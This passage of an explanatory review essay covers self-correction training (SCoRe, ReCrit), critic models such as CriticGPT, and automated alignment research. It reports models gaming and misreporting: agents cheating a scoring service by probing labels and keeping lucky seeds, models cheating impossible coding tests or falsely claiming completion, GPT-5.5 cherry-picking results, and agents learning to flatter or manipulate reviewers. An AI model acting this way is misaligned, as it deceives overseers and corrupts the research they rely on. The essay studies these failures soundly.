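| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same pairs, plus right answers left alone | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the model has learned never to change whether an answer is correct. The examples also come from the original model, and training changes the mistakes a model makes, so the trained model may learn to fix mistakes it no longer makes.

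Kumar and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. Rewarding only correct answers has a similar problem, because the model can earn the reward by improving its first attempt and then leaving it unchanged. Their method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. The first stage rewards the second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second.

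Training with SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 percentage points on mathematics and 9.1 on programming. The original model's mathematics score fell by 11.2 points when it revised its answers, while the trained model's rose by about 4.4, so most of the improvement in mathematics came from eliminating that loss. SCoRe needs an answer key during training, but the finished model works without one.

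*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to scientific questions and directly scores the change between a model's two answers. After its first answer, the model receives a randomly chosen comment that challenges, supports or queries that answer, so the tone gives no clue about whether to change it. The model gains 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and loses 1 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. It gains 0.6 for keeping a right answer and loses 0.1 for staying wrong.

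This helps when, for example, four attempts at one question all end with the right answer, two of them after a correction. A reward for the final answer gives all four the same score, so training doesn't favour any of them. ReCrit scores the two corrected attempts higher.

Xu and colleagues tested this with a small Qwen model on multiple-choice questions and similar problems in chemistry, biology and earth science. When the model was trained with a reward for the final answer, revision corrected 3.9% of answers and changed 3.7% from right to wrong. With the full ReCrit training, it corrected 8.1% and changed 1.7% from right to wrong. Accuracy after revision was 53.0%, compared with 45.4% for the untrained model. The reported accuracy of 55.6% includes a separate model that reads the candidate answers and picks the final one, which in effect adds another pass over the question.

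The model gets a higher reward for correcting a wrong answer than for being right both times. There is no clear sign that it exploited this loophole, since the accuracy of its first answers rose slightly and the training acts mainly on the second answer. A research agent has much more control over its first draft. If developers rewarded it for every flaw it repaired, it could learn to leave flaws in the draft so it can repair them later.

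### Training critics and researchers

SCoRe and ReCrit both depend on known answers, which earlier work on critics tried to do without. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that people noticed more flaws in answers when they could read a model's critiques, and took little extra time, although the biggest increase was in minor flaws.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic trained at OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They were asked to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three tries. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and training rewarded critiques like those they rated highly. The planted bug gave them something definite to look for. They agreed less with one another when rating critiques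 of unaltered code, and critics trained on those ratings were worse.

CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported some bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques contained more real bugs but also more invented ones. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

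More recent work rewards the whole research process. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built 310 tasks from 100 published papers. Each task hides one figure and gives the agent an hour to reproduce the experiment behind it, often at a smaller scale. A judging agent reads the code and the complete record of the run, and can rerun the code. It scores how well the new figure matches the original, whether the results support the paper's claim, how faithfully the agent reproduced the experiment, how well the agent used its computing time, and the agent's scientific integrity.

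They used these scores to train Faraday, a fairly small model that directs GPT-5.5 as its programmer. In one task, the agent had to train a network to produce regular pulses. When training failed at first, GPT-5.5 began to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. When GPT-5.5 worked alone, it steered the network towards the pulses through its starting weights and extra training targets, then selected a version that showed the desired result. With Faraday in charge, the agent recognised that a shortcut would defeat the purpose of the experiment and changed the work, a step that many agents in AutoResearchEval left out.

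Faraday outscored both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of tasks from sciences outside its training. Falck and colleagues also tried to get the same benefit by changing the prompt instead. Over 24 rounds, Claude rewrote GPT-5.5's prompt using the judge's feedback. The final prompt described the failures in detail, but scores hardly improved. This is good evidence that telling a model about its faults can be much less effective than training it, though a prompt cannot block a report as a gate would.

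The gains in rigour are less certain than they appear from the scores. On scientific integrity, Faraday only matched Claude. The judge's rankings also agreed only weakly with those of human experts. The Kendall correlation was 0.19, which means the judge and the experts put a pair of runs in the same order about 60% of the time. Two experts agreed about 65% of the time, and chance agreement would be 50%. Falck and colleagues had chosen tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed most, so the judge may agree with experts more often on ordinary tasks.

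The same kind of judge trained and graded Faraday, so some of Faraday's advantage may come from learning what that judge rewards. In 41 comparisons where the judge strongly favoured Faraday, experts preferred it to both rivals in 29, about twice the number expected by chance. The judge's preferences therefore reflected something that experts value, at least when those preferences were strongest.

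### Learning to please the reviewer

Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 mistakes, its reviewer notices 80, and training removes those 80. The papers are better, but the reviewer misses the 20 mistakes that remain, so its approval no longer helps to distinguish a sound paper from a flawed one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect the same effect when people are the reviewers, because training on human approval concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that people overlook.

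An agent can also learn to raise its score without removing any mistakes. Ding and colleagues point out that when developers train or select a system against its own reviewer, they optimise it for the reviewer's biases. If the reviewer gives higher scores to confident phrasing, the system will write confidently. It could even find phrases that manipulate the reviewer, since training reinforces whatever raises the score.

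The rewriting experiment in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) suggests that this weakness affects more than one reviewer. Two GPT models rewrote 60 papers using four prompts, and scores rose across the prompts, the rewriting models and the three AI reviewers. The rewritten papers also became more alike in style. Some of the increase may be fair, since clear writing helps any reader, but rewriting cannot add a missing experiment. The two GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which could reflect a preference for GPT's style or just greater sensitivity to wording.

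*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) warns that optimising for AI reviewers' scores could reward assertive language over better evidence. *Review Arcade* (2026) links this problem to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and simulates authors who repeatedly revise their papers to satisfy AI reviews.

These experiments show that an agent could exploit its reviewer, but not how often agents trained on reviews learn to do so. Models do cheat on other kinds of score. According to developers' figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29%. A second agent may not catch the cheating. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces the HackBench benchmark and finds that current research agents cannot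 locate such hacks well enough.

Falck and colleagues hope that judging a run after it is complete will give the agent less room to cheat than a fixed test it can target. Nobody yet knows whether this holds under heavier training. Planted errors offer a firmer basis for training critics, because the critic earns its reward by finding a particular fault, regardless of what the author or reviewer thinks of the critic's style.

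### From a proof checker to a model's opinion

If agents can learn to satisfy critics, the safest course may be to rely on checks they cannot influence. Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by whether passing guarantees that a claim is true and by how hard it is for a false claim to pass. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|
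| Proof checker | The formal statement may not express the intended claim |
| Running tests on code or data | A wrong method may give the right output |
| Physical measurement or simulation | The explanation of the result may be false |
| Tracing a claim to its source | The source may not support the conclusion |
| A learned score that stands in for the goal | The score may fail on unfamiliar cases |
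| Human expert judgement | The agent may have misled the expert |
| Agreement among agents | The agents may share an error |
| A model's own opinion | The model may favour its own output or be easy to manipulate |

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, and it rejects an invalid step however persuasive the argument is. But someone has to translate the original claim into that language, and the program cannot check whether the translation is faithful. If the formal version accidentally includes two contradictory assumptions, for example, any conclusion follows from them, and the checker would accept a valid proof of a theorem that applies to nothing.

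Ding and colleagues find that research systems mostly rely on the weaker checks. Of the 24 working systems they examined, developers disclosed how reported results were selected for 16, and described a method for checking that an idea was new for only nine. Nine of the 24 systems were said to feed their results back into the next round of research. Seven of these used an internal measure, such as a benchmark score or an automated review, to guide the next round, and the developers of another claimed such feedback without showing how it worked. Only CAMEO, a materials-research system older than today's language-model agents, used an outside measurement to choose each next experiment.

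These counts are approximate. A second person classified ten of the systems from their abstracts and agreed with the first on 90% of the labels for released material but only half of the labels for autonomy.

The ranking also leaves out how much of a conclusion each check covers. Rerunning the forecasting code ranks above asking an expert, but only the expert would notice the broken baseline. Ding and colleagues make a related point about systems that combine several checks. A robotic laboratory can establish that a reaction took place, but the measurement does not test the agent's explanation of why. A reader who knows the laboratory result is sound may trust the explanation too much.

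### A benchmark as the judge

Outside checks are hard to apply to alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Wen and colleagues want to automate this research because they have far more promising ideas than researchers to pursue them. But researchers cannot safely run direct tests of many of its central questions, such as whether a future model will secretly work against its developers.

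Wen and colleagues chose a part of the field that a number can judge. In weak-to-strong supervision, a strong model has to learn from the labels of a weaker one, much as people might one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*),

where *w* is the accuracy of the weak teacher, *s* is that of the strong model trained with the new method, and *c* is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

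Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 combined hours of work and cost about $18,000. The agents had no access to the test labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test.

They also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted:

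- In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could judge answers without using either model.
- In programming, they ran the code to see whether it worked.
- They changed their prediction for one test example at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct label.
- They trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built the next round on it.

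When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions suppressed the cheating only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. The scoring service was an external check because the agents could not edit it, but they could still learn enough from it to undermine it.

When the researchers tried the methods on other data, the best one worked on both mathematics and programming, and a second worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the leading methods on Anthropic's production systems, where it gained 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect this was because the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak, not because the method cannot work there.

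In a later project, agents tried to fix ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy, and their remedies were tested on existing benchmarks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that the best remedies also worked in new situations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These remedies could also outperform the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers. Each human had up to eight hours and submitted one idea without testing or refining it, so the comparison favours the agents.

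In its account of this project, Anthropic responds directly to Bowkis and colleagues. It accepts that automated research can be dangerous where flawed human judgement decides what is right, and argues that an objective benchmark decides in this case. This is a good answer for the ten problems, but it moves the human judgement to an earlier stage, because somebody has to decide whether a benchmark for deception really measures deception. Wen and colleagues similarly expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

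### Who checks the critic?

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider what happens when no benchmark can settle the question. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps to assess whether the next is safe, and people hand over more of the research each time. They assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage the research, but worry that an honest assessment could still be convincing and wrong.

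A developer could have a critic review the assessment, but measuring the critic's reliability requires assessments whose errors are already known. No such assessments exist for the most important questions. A second critic could grade the first, but someone would then have to establish that the second critic is reliable.

More research does not solve this if the studies share an assumption. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is unsafe and runs ten studies. A safe model always passes a study, and an unsafe one passes half the time. If the studies are independent and the model passes all ten, the probability that it is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all the studies rest on the same false theory of how models behave, and that any model would then pass them. After ten passes, the probability that the model is unsafe is still 9.2%,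 and further studies of the same kind could never bring it below about 9.1%.

Agents may share more assumptions than human researchers do, because many of them are copies of one model. They may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

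One reply is to train agents on research that people can check and hope that their good judgement carries over to harder research that people can't. Faraday's success outside its own field is encouraging, but the same judge graded its work inside and outside that field. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm the judgement has carried over without a way to grade the harder research, and the lack of one was the original problem.

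Another reply is to divide a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably, for example by having two AI systems debate a claim until their disagreement comes down to one point. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, such as how far results from a deliberately misaligned model apply to a normal one. The answers also have to be recombined, and no existing method does this well when the uncertainties are connected, as in the ten studies.

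Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, looks for an answer in how science is organised. Human scientists are fallible too, and no final authority checks them all. Törnberg proposes that agents earn the right to publish by reviewing others, and that reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Reviewers would record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. Other reviewers would assess the reviews, and a correction to one paper would point to the later papers that depend on it.

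This proposal accepts that no critic is final and tries to make errors easier to find over time. It is largely untested, and Törnberg warns that rules that work for people may fail for agents, which can be copied or replaced and so have less reason to protect a reputation. It also depends on having time to correct mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues recall that physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light, until experiments and a better theory ended the idea. That mistake did little harm in the meantime, but if developers wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe, they may discover the error only after releasing it.

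Testing a critic on cases with known answers can settle some doubts about it. Mayo settled her doubts about her scales this way, by weighing books whose weight she knew. Bowkis and colleagues suggest similar tests for research agents, using questions that only specialists can answer or recent results that the models have not seen. A critic that fails these tests is unreliable, but passing them shows only that it can judge research that people already understand. A developer would still have to decide how far to trust it on a model more capable than any they have tested.
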